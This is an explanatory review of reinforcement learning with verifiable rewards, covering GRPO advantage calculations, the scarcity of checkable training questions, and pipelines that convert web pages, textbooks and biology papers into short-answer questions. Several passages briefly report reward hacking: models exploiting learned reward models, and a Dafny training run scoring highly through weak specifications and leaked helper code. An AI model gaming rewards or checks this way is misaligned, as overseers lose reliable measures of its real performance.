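# Converting free-form text into checkable questions for reinforcement learning

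## Why reinforcement learning needs questions with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having it answer questions, scoring its answers with an automatic check, and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. It works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check answers easily. Most other kinds of writing are harder to use. History books and medical case reports, for example, contain plenty of knowledge but rarely come with questions and an answer key. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to fill this gap by generating checkable questions from ordinary text.

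### From raw text to a base model

A language model reads and writes in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the model is given the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a passage on electricity in which "Electric force grows with charge" is followed by "size". If the model gives "size" a probability of 10%, its penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At 50%, the penalty is about 0.7. Pretraining reduces the sum of these penalties over an enormous collection of text, which nobody has to label because it already contains every next token.

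Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but may not answer questions correctly. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained the base model behind its R1 reasoning model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports 20 trillion tokens for a more recent model. One way to get better answers from a base model is to have it first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in words and symbols that ends in an answer. Pretraining text contains some of this reasoning, but much of what people publish is the finished result, without the false starts and checking that led to it.

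### Sample, score, adjust

RLVR trains the chain of thought indirectly. For each question, the model produces several rollouts, which are complete attempts containing both reasoning and an answer. A verifier compares each final answer with a stored reference answer and returns a score. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in higher-scoring rollouts and lowers it for those in lower-scoring ones. The trainer needs to supply only a question and a reliable way to tell whether the answer is right, not a worked solution.

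The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024). The usual practice before then, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trained a second model on people's preferences between answers and used its scores as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that second model with a fixed function that gave 10 points if the answer was verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* also subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to preserve the model's other abilities. The training set held 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with a constraint that a program could test.

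Guo and colleagues trained a base model with reinforcement learning, using no worked solutions. They sampled 16 rollouts per question, checked mathematical answers by rule, and checked programs by running them against tests. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen models find ways to get high reward scores without answering well. They also left mathematical proofs out of the training data because proofs were too hard to check.

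### The advantage calculation

A raw score of 1 or 0 does not say how strongly to adjust the model. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the rule that most work on RLVR now uses or modifies, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods trained a separate model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. GRPO simply compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same question:

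A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the advantage. When it is positive, training makes the rollout's tokens more likely, and when it is negative, less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The same sum for other results:

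| Correct out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

(Some implementations divide by n − 1 when they compute the deviation, which is why *NGRPO* (2025) gives +2.47 and −0.35 for one correct answer in eight.)

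A rare success gets a larger advantage than a routine one. The top and bottom rows matter more here. In both, all eight rollouts get the same score, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, but a small constant in the denominator, as in the version in *F-GRPO* (2026), makes the result zero. The question then contributes nothing to the update, even though the computer has generated and scored eight attempts, possibly thousands of tokens each.

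Changing the formula mostly does not help. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, but subtracting the mean still leaves every advantage at zero when all the rollouts fail. *NGRPO* adds an imaginary perfect rollout to each group, so that eight failures all receive a negative advantage. That pushes the model away from what it tried but gives it no example of what would have worked.

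The calculation has a second weakness, which becomes important once questions offer a list of options. Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it reinforces bad reasoning that ends in a lucky guess as much as it would a sound derivation.

### Which questions still yield a signal

A question is useful to a given model if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) call such a question an effective example in *Golden Goose*. The chance that a question is effective depends on the model's probability of success, p, and the number of rollouts, K. If the rollouts are independent, the probability that they include both correct and incorrect answers is 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). With eight rollouts, this probability is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p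 = 0.95 and under 8% at p = 0.01.

Sampling more rollouts makes some of the hard questions usable. With 64 rollouts per question, the number Shao and colleagues used, a question the model solves 1% of the time produces a group with both correct and incorrect answers 47% of the time, but this takes eight times as much compute. More rollouts don't help with questions the model always or never solves.

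Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested whether models can learn an answer they rarely produce at the start. They rewarded models only for producing one exact line of film dialogue. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line showed no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. They also found that with partial credit for coming close, a model can learn behaviour that it almost never produced at the start. But partial credit needs a meaningful measure of closeness, and it is not obvious what that would be for a date or a name.

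The supply of useful examples also shrinks during training. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports that groups with no signal become more frequent because the model learns to solve the easy questions every time but still fails the hard ones. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) attributes most training plateaus to questions that were too easy, questions that were effectively impossible, or faults in the data or verifier that made a shortcut easier than reasoning.

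The last of these is the most awkward because the scores look healthy while it happens. *Automating Formal Verification* describes a case in Dafny, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. A first training run reached 53.9% of the available reward on held-out tasks, but part of that came from specifications so weak that satisfying them proved little, and from helper code that leaked into the task. After stricter filtering, the same kind of training ended at 9.7%. The two task sets differ in difficulty, so the drop doesn't measure cheating alone. The proof checker was sound throughout, but the questions it was given to check were flawed, which is a risk for anyone who produces questions by the million.

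### The shortage

RLVR needs questions with correct reference answers, at the right difficulty for the current model, and new ones as the model improves. *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pretraining collections contain more than a trillion tokens, while existing reinforcement learning datasets contain fewer than 10 billion, mostly mathematics and code. The DeepScaler dataset has 40,000 mathematics problems, and OpenR1-Math has 220,000. The largest dataset in the paper's comparison, NVIDIA's Nemotron post-training data, has 3.9 million items, only a small part of them outside mathematics, code and science.

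Token counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a short question can support a lot of training. The 26,000 mathematics questions used for DeepSeek-R1 average 122 tokens, or about three million in total, but the model generated 16 rollouts for each question, of up to 32,768 tokens at first and later up to twice that. The narrow range of subjects is harder to dismiss. Besides mathematics, the automatically checked data for R1 consisted of programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. For writing, factual questions and role-play, DeepSeek used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 steps because it was concerned that the model would learn to exploit them.

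Reinforcement learning has since expanded to more kinds of tasks. NVIDIA's 2026 training run for Nemotron 3 Ultra also covers office work, web search, operating a computer terminal, safety and chat. Many of these tasks run in purpose-built software environments, and Lu and colleagues argue that hand-designed environments are difficult to scale beyond a few hundred. *DE-Venus* (2026) still describes the cost of verified answers as a basic bottleneck for RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, states that RLVR applies only where someone can verify the output objectively, and that even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

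Models can use up their training questions. The clearest evidence comes from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on 136,000 examples for more than 20,000 GPU-hours. When Lu and colleagues tested the finished model on those examples, only about 25%, or roughly 34,000, were still effective for training. On the rest, the model always succeeded or always failed. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the same data raised its scores by 0.63 percentage points in mathematics, 0.95 in coding and 0.13 in science. A stronger four-billion-parameter model stopped improving on this data much sooner, after about 300 steps.

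The 25% figure describes one model and depends on how many rollouts each question gets, so a question that the model solves once in a hundred tries would usually count as dead. Some of the other 75% are there because the model learned to solve them during training. Neither point makes those questions more useful for the next round of training, and the tiny gains from further training suggest that the data had run low for this model and recipe.

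### Three ways to get a check out of text

Ordinary text is the obvious place to look for more, and it covers nearly everything people write about. The difficulty is that it states things without asking anything. Consider an invented passage about a bank run:

> A bank lost 40 million of its 100 million in deposits in two days. Each depositor had reason to leave before the others, because the bank could not pay everyone at once. The central bank lent to it only on the third day. Most historians think the central bank should have lent sooner, but some reply that a rescue would have rewarded reckless lending.

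Researchers have turned documents, such as an account of a bank run, into tasks in three ways. In the Webscale-RL pipeline of Cen and colleagues, a language model writes questions with short answers that the document supports, such as how much the bank lost in two days. Lu and colleagues remove a stretch of reasoning, perhaps the sentence on why depositors hurried to withdraw their money, and have the model pick the missing text from a list that includes wrong options. Dong and colleagues stop a text at some point, let the model reason, and reward it if it correctly predicts the next token. In all three, the reference answer comes from the document, so no expert has to solve the problem first.

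Some of the passage's four sentences are easier to turn into checkable questions than others. A simple rule can match the amount in the first and the day in the third. The second gives an explanation, and a correct answer might share almost no words with it. The fourth reports a disagreement. A verifier could mark answers to "What do most historians hold?" because the passage contains the answer. Whether the central bank should have lent sooner is the more interesting question, but the passage contains no reference answer for it.

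## Rewriting documents into short-answer questions

The most direct way to turn a document into a checkable question is to ask for something short that the document states, such as a number, a name or a date. Some research groups collect existing questions from homework sites or textbooks and keep those with a clear answer, while others have a language model write a new question from a document. Collected questions usually come with an answer written by a person, but they exist only where somebody has set exercises. A model can write questions about almost any document, but their quality depends on the model and the checks that follow.

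### Harvesting questions from websites

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called WebInstruct-verified from WebInstruct, an older collection of about 5 million questions and instructions from educational websites and the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. They went back to the original pages and dropped every question without a clearly identifiable human-written answer, including those whose answers were visible only to members. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected the questions with short, clearly verifiable answers, which left about 1 million. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled these by subject, answer type and difficulty. Because mathematics dominated the collection, Ma and colleagues removed all mathematics questions below university level.

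Finally, Ma and colleagues filtered the questions by difficulty, having Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each one eight times. They discarded the questions it always got wrong, because many of these were probably garbled or unanswerable, and the ones it always got right, because they were too easy. About 230,000 questions remained, less than 5% of the original entries, in mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance, the social sciences and the humanities.

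This filter resembles the definition of an effective example, but it uses Gemini's success rate rather than that of the model being trained. A much smaller model might still learn from a question that Gemini always solves, and might find one that Gemini solves once in eight attempts too hard to learn from. The filter also removes sound questions that are too hard for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the dataset contains little that this early-2025 model could not do and will be less useful for stronger models.

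### Harvesting questions from textbooks

In *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) used textbooks instead, reasoning that experts write them and that web pages now contain a lot of unreliable AI-generated text. They crawled the web for PDF books, removed those whose metadata marked them as restricted, and used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to sort the rest by subject and discard anything below university level. This left about 12,800 books.

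TextbookReasoning is a dataset of 651,840 question-and-answer pairs drawn from books. Llama extracted the pairs from chunks of 4,096 tokens under two standards. The strict standard required multi-step reasoning and a complete solution in the text, while the loose one required only a complete question and a complete answer. This produced 945,683 pairs. Filtering then removed 177,790 near-duplicates, 39,126 pairs flagged as defective, and 76,927 flagged for overlap with standard tests, which left 69% of the extracted pairs.

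| Subject | Books | Pairs extracted | Pairs kept | Kept per book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,578 | 560,162 | 424,714 | 269 |
| Medicine and biology | 2,305 | 229,535 | 134,488 | 58 |
| Chemistry | 1,017 | 72,735 | 32,157 | 32 |
| Physics | 1,685 | 59,094 | 41,443 | 25 |
| Economics | 158 | 1,945 | 1,296 | 8 |
| Computer science | 6,057 | 22,212 | 17,742 | 3 |

Mathematics books make up 12% of the library but supply 65% of the questions. More than 60% of the mathematics chunks contained a usable question, compared with fewer than 10% in the other subjects. Harvesting questions therefore reproduces much of the imbalance it was meant to fix, because the subjects short of checkable questions are largely those whose textbooks have few exercises with printed answers.

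Even harvested questions need rewriting. Many of the extracted ones cited other parts of the book or left out necessary information, so Fan and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, repair each question-answer pair using the source text. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 13.2% across 14 tests when trained on the raw pairs and 58.3% when trained on the repaired ones. However, they trained it to imitate complete written solutions, so poor solutions would do more damage than in RLVR, which needs only the final answer.

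All their experiments used this kind of imitation, called supervised fine-tuning, and they left reinforcement learning to future work. Qwen2.5-7B trained on TextbookReasoning scored slightly below Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which averaged 58.8%. The same model reached 61.0% when trained on the full MegaScience mixture, which has 1.25 million items and also includes selected questions from two other datasets. These results suggest that the textbook questions are useful teaching material, but they don't test whether the reference answers work as a source of reward.

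### What harvested questions taught General-Reasoner

Ma and colleagues used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO to train Qwen base models of 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning first. A rollout received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, less a small penalty if the answer's length differed from that of the reference answer, and −0.5 if it contained no recognisable final answer. They used a small verifier model to check whether answers matched. Training on 32 H100 GPUs took about two days for the 4B and 7B models and four days for the 14B models.

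The 7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law, rose from 47.7% to 58.9%. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 57.0%. The best of the new models, built on Qwen3-14B, scored 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Its base model scored 45.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 50.0%.

To find out how much the variety of subjects contributed, Ma and colleagues retrained two of the models on only the mathematics questions. SuperGPQA, in the table below, covers 285 graduate disciplines.

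| Model and training data | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained base | 47.7 | 26.7 | 29.3 | 34.7 |
| 7B, mathematics only | 56.9 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 49.1 |
| 7B, all subjects | 58.9 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 |
| 14B, untrained base | 53.3 | 30.7 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| 14B, mathematics only | 64.8 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 48.6 |
| 14B, all subjects | 66.6 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 53.9 |

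(The main results give the 7B model 38.8 on GPQA-Diamond, not 34.3, so small differences on that test deserve little weight.)

Training on mathematics alone produced most of the improvement on MMLU-Pro, a general exam. It accounted for 9.2 of the 7B model's 11.2-point gain, or 82%, and 86% of the 14B model's gain. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the same 7B base and trained mainly on mathematics, scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, at 59.4%. On SuperGPQA, mathematics alone accounted for only 41% of the 7B model's gain and 56% of the 14B model's. This is decent evidence that questions from other subjects helped, although the full dataset also has more questions than its mathematics portion, which may explain some of the difference.

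The 7B model's results by subject on MMLU-Pro are consistent with this. It gained 17 points in chemistry and mathematics, but only 8 in history and 7 in law. In history and philosophy it finished slightly behind Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The 4B model, built on the newer Qwen3, doesn't fully fit this pattern. It gained 13 points in history and 16 in philosophy, though only 3 in law.

### Writing new questions from web pages

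Most web pages contain no exercises to extract. In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore had Llama 3.3 70B write questions that do not appear in the source. They drew documents from two public pretraining collections, DCLM-baseline and the more mathematical FineMath. A language model first scored each document on completeness, complexity, technical correctness and amount of reasoning. For documents with top marks on complexity and reasoning, the model then wrote a difficult, self-contained question, along with a reference answer if it could derive one from the document.

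After removing near-duplicates and overlaps with tests, Yuan and colleagues had 2.8 million questions. The collection leaned less towards mathematics than WebInstruct and had more physics, computer science and social science. They do not state how many documents the scoring step rejected.

The model was free to ask whatever a document supports, and a simple check can't mark most of the questions it wrote. About 82% of the questions have a reference answer, but only 10.7% have a one-word answer and another 20.0% have an answer of two to nine words. Together, these two groups contain roughly 860,000 questions whose answers are short enough for a simple check. Another 50.9% have answers of ten words or more, which Yuan and colleagues describe as typically a short summary from the document or useful clues. Such an answer may help a reader judge a response, but it is hard to use as an answer key.

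Like Fan and colleagues, they tested the questions mainly by fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 1.5 million questions with responses from Llama 3.3 70B, had a higher average score on three tests than Meta's instruction-tuned version. At 2.8 million training examples, it scored 46.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 37.5% for the same model trained on WebInstruct. However, the two datasets differed in both their questions and the models that wrote the responses.

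One small experiment did use the reference answers. Yuan and colleagues took 12,349 science questions and kept only the 7,646 on which the larger Llama's response agreed with the reference answer. Fine-tuning on this subset gave 32.15% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 31.82% for the full set, a difference of less than one question out of 198. The 38% of cases in which the larger Llama's response did not match the document's answer may be more informative than these scores, but the experiment does not show which of the two was wrong.

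### The Webscale-RL pipeline

Cen and colleagues designed the Webscale-RL pipeline specifically for reinforcement learning, so they required short answers from the start. They reasoned that extracting a fact from a document is much easier than solving a hard problem, and that a cheaper model can do it. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to filter documents and write questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to classify documents and check the results.

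The invented passage about a bank run is a convenient test case for each stage.

**Filtering.** Simple rules first remove obviously low-quality documents. GPT-4.1 then rejects pages that are mostly menus, headers and footers, as well as fragments without enough context to verify an answer. The bank passage might well fail here, since it names neither the bank nor the year, so we will assume it passes as part of a longer article that names both.

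**Domain and personas.** GPT-4.1-mini assigns the document to a domain, such as healthcare or commerce, and lists up to three personas, meaning kinds of reader who would be interested in it. The domain determines which example questions GPT-4.1 is given in the next step, and the personas are meant to produce different questions from the same text. The bank article would probably go under commerce, and its personas might be a financial analyst, an economics student and a historian.

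GPT-4.1 takes on one persona at a time and writes a question and an answer using only information from the document. The model being trained never sees the document, so the question has to include any context needed to answer it. The answer has to be short and easy to verify.

GPT-4.1-mini checks each question-answer pair against the document. It rejects the pair if the document does not support the answer or if the question gives the answer away.

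Here is what these rules would probably do with some possible questions about the bank:

| Question | Reference answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the bank lose in two days? | 40 million | Breaks the rules for writing, because it doesn't identify the bank |
| A bank with 100 million in deposits loses 40 million in two days. What share has it lost? | 40% | Kept |
| If a bank cannot pay everyone at once, why would its depositors hurry to leave? | Because it cannot pay everyone at once | Rejected as an answer leak |
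| On which day of the run on this bank (named in full) did the central bank lend to it? | The third | Kept |
| What do most historians think the central bank should have done about this run (bank and year given)? | Lent sooner | Kept |

The pipeline easily turns the figures and the date into short-answer questions. The explanation of why depositors ran is the hardest part to convert, though it is the most useful sentence in the passage for understanding bank runs. A question that mentions the bank's inability to pay gives away the answer, and without that detail a good answer takes a sentence or two, which is too long for a short-answer question.

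The surviving questions also train different abilities. A model can work out the 40% from the question, but it has to recall the third day from pretraining or guess it. Since training can only reinforce answers the model already produces, questions like the second can improve its recall of facts it learned only partly in pretraining, but they teach new facts poorly. The pipeline has no difficulty filter like the one Ma and colleagues used, so it doesn't remove questions that a given model always or never answers correctly.

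Cen and colleagues publish a worked example based on a Wikipedia article about Alterna Bank, a Canadian direct bank. The financial-analyst persona yields a question about whether the bank is a member of the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the answer is yes. A model that knows nothing about Alterna has at least an even chance of getting this right, and probably a better one, since deposit insurance is normal for a Canadian bank. The commerce-student persona yields a question about what is notable about how customers access their accounts, and the answer is a full sentence saying that some accounts are accessible through branches. Neither question requires much reasoning, and an exact-match rule could not mark the second.

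A final step, decontamination, removes questions that overlap with the tests used for evaluation. Cen and colleagues did this with lm-eval-harness, a standard toolkit. Yuan and colleagues had earlier used the same toolkit's method, which looks for shared runs of 13 words or tokens, and it removed 0.026% of their questions. Fan and colleagues later checked a 1.1-million-question version of NaturalReasoning against a longer list of tests, using a language model to look for paraphrases as well. They found 66,000 overlapping items, or about 6%, so a check for shared wording evidently misses many overlaps.

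### What the pipeline produced

Cen and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 1 million documents and obtained about 1.2 million questions. They don't state how much each stage discarded. Each document can yield at most three questions, so at least 400,000 documents must have contributed, and about 60% of the possible questions were never generated or failed a check.

About 550,000 of the questions come from DCLM web pages and 350,000 from Wikipedia. The dataset includes subjects that earlier reinforcement learning datasets barely covered, such as lifestyle (more than 8.6% of the total) and commerce (more than 3.3%). The other 300,000 or so questions come from mathematical and programming sources. Half of these come from OpenMathReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning, which researchers had already built for training models to reason, so about an eighth of the dataset hardly counts as converted from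 ordinary text.

### Testing Webscale-RL against continued pretraining

Cen and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on 10,000 converted questions with reasoning written by GPT-4.1. They then ran GRPO on 150,000 of the 1.2 million questions, with 16 rollouts per question, and used a judge model to check whether each answer matched the reference answer.

For comparison, they continued pretraining the same base model on 1 million documents, including the sources of the questions. Three further baselines were trained the same way on improved versions of the text. The strongest of these, Generative Data Refinement (GDR), used GPT-4.1 to clean up or discard poor documents. All the baselines then received the same fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, so that they would not lose points just for answering in the wrong format.

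| Test | Base model | Continued pretraining | GDR | Webscale-RL | Lead over GDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 37.8 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 43.7 | +3.8 |
| Big-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 41.2 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 48.3 | +2.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 20.8 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.2 | +2.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 47.6 | 44.0 | 44.4 | 58.0 | +13.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 78.5 | +1.1 |
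| MBPP (programming) | 54.6 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.8 | +0.2 |
| Average | 47.6 | 48.3 | 48.7 | 52.1 | +3.4 |

Reinforcement learning did best overall and brought the 3B model a good part of the way to Qwen2.5-7B's average of 58.2. The improvement was very uneven, with MATH500 supplying 13.6 of the 23.4 points (58%) in its seven leads over GDR. Without MATH500, the average lead falls from 3.4 points to 1.6. Part of the MATH500 lead comes from GDR scoring 3.2 points below the untrained model. The programming scores hardly moved, which Cen and colleagues attribute to the small amount of code in the data.

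Although the dataset's main selling point is its breadth, it had its largest effect on mathematics. Possible explanations are that reinforcement learning is known to help with mathematics and that roughly a sixth of the questions came from dedicated mathematical sources, including a collection of ready-made problems.

The evidence for broader improvement rests mainly on MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench. GPQA-Diamond adds almost nothing, because its questions have four options and every 3B model in the comparison scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The gains on the other two benchmarks are probably real, but it isn't clear that general questions caused them. Ma and colleagues had found that mathematics questions alone could raise MMLU-Pro by 9 points in a somewhat larger model. All the baselines in the Webscale-RL comparison learn by imitating text, so the results show that reinforcement learning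 on these questions worked better than more imitation training. They don't establish whether these questions work better than an ordinary mathematics dataset with the same amount of reinforcement learning. A run on such a dataset would be the most informative addition.

### The claim of 100 times fewer tokens

Cen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also report that reinforcement learning matches continued pretraining with up to 100 times fewer tokens. The figure comes from MMLU-Pro, where reinforcement learning on about 10 million tokens did as well as continued pretraining on 1 billion.

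This comparison counts only the tokens in the source documents. If 15,000 questions came from documents totalling 10 million tokens, the count is 10 million, however much text the model generates while practising on the questions. This fairly measures how much the method gets out of a limited supply of text, but it leaves out most of the computation.

With 100 million source tokens, the model's average rose by 4.4 points, almost exactly the gain from the full run of 150,000 questions, so the two are presumably the same run. Ten million source tokens would then correspond to about 15,000 questions and, at 16 rollouts each, about 240,000 rollouts of up to 2,560 tokens. If the average rollout was 500 tokens long, which is only a guess, the model generated and learned from about 120 million tokens, and the hundredfold advantage shrinks to about eightfold. If every rollout had reached the limit,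 the total would be about 614 million tokens and the advantage would be less than twofold.

This still omits the judge model, which marked all 240,000 answers. Cen and colleagues call the cost of judging a bottleneck for larger runs. It also omits GPT-4.1, which read every document that passed the first rules and then wrote a question for each persona. GPT-4.1 is presumably far larger than the model in training. Because the questions are reusable, a group could spread the cost of writing them over many training runs, but it would have to pay the full amount before the first.

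The baseline was also easy to match. Continued pretraining on a million documents raised MMLU-Pro by only 2.1 points, from 37.8 to 39.9, as expected for a model that had already been trained on trillions of tokens of similar text. So the claim is that reinforcement learning gained about two points with a hundredth of the source text. It may also have used less computation overall, but the experiment doesn't establish how much less, and a factor of 100 looks very unlikely.

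### Questions from biology papers

Web pages and encyclopaedias contain relatively little current research. For *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) instead made questions from 77,700 biology papers, nearly half of them from the American Society for Microbiology and the rest from two PLoS journals and the Semantic Scholar database. They noticed that the mix of topics in existing biology datasets doesn't match current research. Computational biology accounts for 45% of the subject labels on recent biology articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, but only 0.6% of those on the biology questions in TextbookReasoning, which has far more botany and zoology.

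The pipeline cuts each paper into passages and has a language model rate them for relevance to filter out reference lists and copyright notices. A model then writes a question with one or two sentences of context, and a grader scores it from 1 to 10. The grader gives a very low score to questions with phrases such as "the study" or "Figure", because these refer to a paper the reader may not have.

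Hsu and colleagues wrote separate instructions for multiple-choice and short-answer questions. For a short-answer question, the passage must meet all nine criteria for completeness, difficulty and accuracy, and the answer must be a single name, entity or value. Otherwise the model returns nothing. Most of the 345,000 questions in the finished dataset are multiple-choice, which suggests that research papers yield single-word answers less readily than Wikipedia does. However, the mix may partly reflect how often Hsu and colleagues used each set of instructions, since they do not report how many passages failed each one.

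The last step adjusts the mix of topics. A classifier labels each question by topic, and a program removes questions from over-represented topics until the distribution resembles PubMed's. The closest match keeps 126,700 questions, or 37%. A looser version, which gives rare topics more weight, keeps 152,000.

Hsu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a model that already reasons at length, on 50,000 of these questions. Its average score on five biology tests rose from 33.7% to 40.4%. Fine-tuning on questions from the same set, with answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, raised the average to only 36.2%, so reinforcement learning was clearly more effective. The advantage of these questions over others is less certain. Reinforcement learning on 29,000 biology questions from Nemotron-Science, which NVIDIA generated with language models and did not base on papers, reached 39.2%, and the error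 margin overlaps with that of the 40.4% result.

A longer run on about 150,000 questions produced the released model, BioAlchemist-8B:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | BioAlchemist-8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 42.7 | 46.2 | +3.5 |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 8.4 | 22.3 | +13.9 |
| Cloning Scenarios | 5.8 | 15.2 | +9.4 |
| PubMedQA (questions about abstracts) | 69.0 | 68.3 | −0.7 |
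| GPQA-Diamond, biology only | 42.6 | 62.1 | +19.5 |
| Average | 33.7 | 42.8 | +9.1 |

As with Webscale-RL, one test accounts for much of the improvement. The biology part of GPQA-Diamond has 19 questions, so a rise of 19.5 points means about four more correct answers, which account for 43% of the total gain. On SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios, both multiple-choice tests, the untrained model scored below 10%, although guessing among five options would give 20%. This is probably because the model often ran out of its 4,096-token limit or didn't give its answer in the required format. Training used the same length limit and included small rewards for correct formatting, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its answers, which is useful but doesn't show that it got better at biology.

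Hsu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to topic matching. Of the four versions compared, the one that matched PubMed most closely had the best average, 41.8% against 39.4% to 40.4% for the others. But they did not train on a sample with the original topics, so it is hard to separate the effect of matching from that of reinforcement learning on biology questions in general.

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biology questions from NaturalReasoning and TextbookReasoning, about 50,000 from each, but did not use these questions for reinforcement learning because they could not easily convert them into a checkable form. Both datasets come with reference answers for most or all of their questions, so at least in biology, having a reference answer was not enough to make a question easy to convert.

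### Models trained on converted questions

Most of the models publicly documented as trained this way are small and come from the groups that built the datasets. Ma and colleagues released General-Reasoner in 4B, 7B and 14B versions, all trained with reinforcement learning on WebInstruct-verified, and Hsu and colleagues released BioAlchemist-8B. Fan and colleagues released seven models fine-tuned on MegaScience, without reinforcement learning. Cen and colleagues released their questions and pipeline code.

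Other researchers have begun to reuse the material, with changes that hint at its weak points. *Search2Skill* (2026) describes a training set of about 2,000 main questions from WebInstruct-verified, each with three similar ones. The answers came from a newer model, Qwen3.7-Max, rather than the original web pages. The set includes only main questions that Qwen3-8B consistently failed, because the aim was to train a model to look things up when it lacks the knowledge to answer. A model would learn nothing from these questions under plain RLVR, where it can't look things up.

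*ARES* (2026) extends the Webscale-RL approach to open-ended questions. Its pipeline also starts from pretraining documents and assigns domains and personas, but the model writes a rubric, a list of criteria for marking responses, along with each question and answer. A question about why the bank's depositors ran could then stay in the dataset, but grading it would mean judging the response on several criteria instead of matching it against a short answer.

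## Checking a free-form answer against the reference

Suppose the reference answer to the question about the share of deposits the bank lost is "40%". The answers "two fifths" and "40 million of 100 million" are also correct, but a program that compares strings would mark both wrong. A better program could convert fractions and percentages to a common format, but it would still need one rule for numbers written as words and another for ratios inside a sentence. Neither rule would help if the answer to the next question were the name of a chemical.

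Even good mathematical software can reject correct answers. Ma and colleagues tried Math-Verify, a program that tests whether two expressions are equivalent. It rejected "4.9 N·m" when the reference was "4.9 J", although a joule is a newton-metre. It also rejected two correct pressures because the model had put them in a sentence and given one as 26.32 instead of 26.3. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted as correct, Math-Verify accepted only 22.2%. It did worst on lists and strings of words, and it could fail on multiple-choice questions if the model wrote out the option instead of giving its letter.

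Researchers have replaced such rules in two ways. Some have a second language model compare the answer with the reference. Others measure how probable the reference answer becomes after the model's reasoning.

### General-Verifier

Ma and colleagues considered Gemini too expensive to mark every rollout, so they trained a small judge model, General-Verifier, to imitate it. They fine-tuned a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on the answers Gemini had written when they filtered WebInstruct-verified, and on Gemini's verdicts on those answers. General-Verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the short final answer from the rollout. It writes a brief comparison and ends with "true" or "false".

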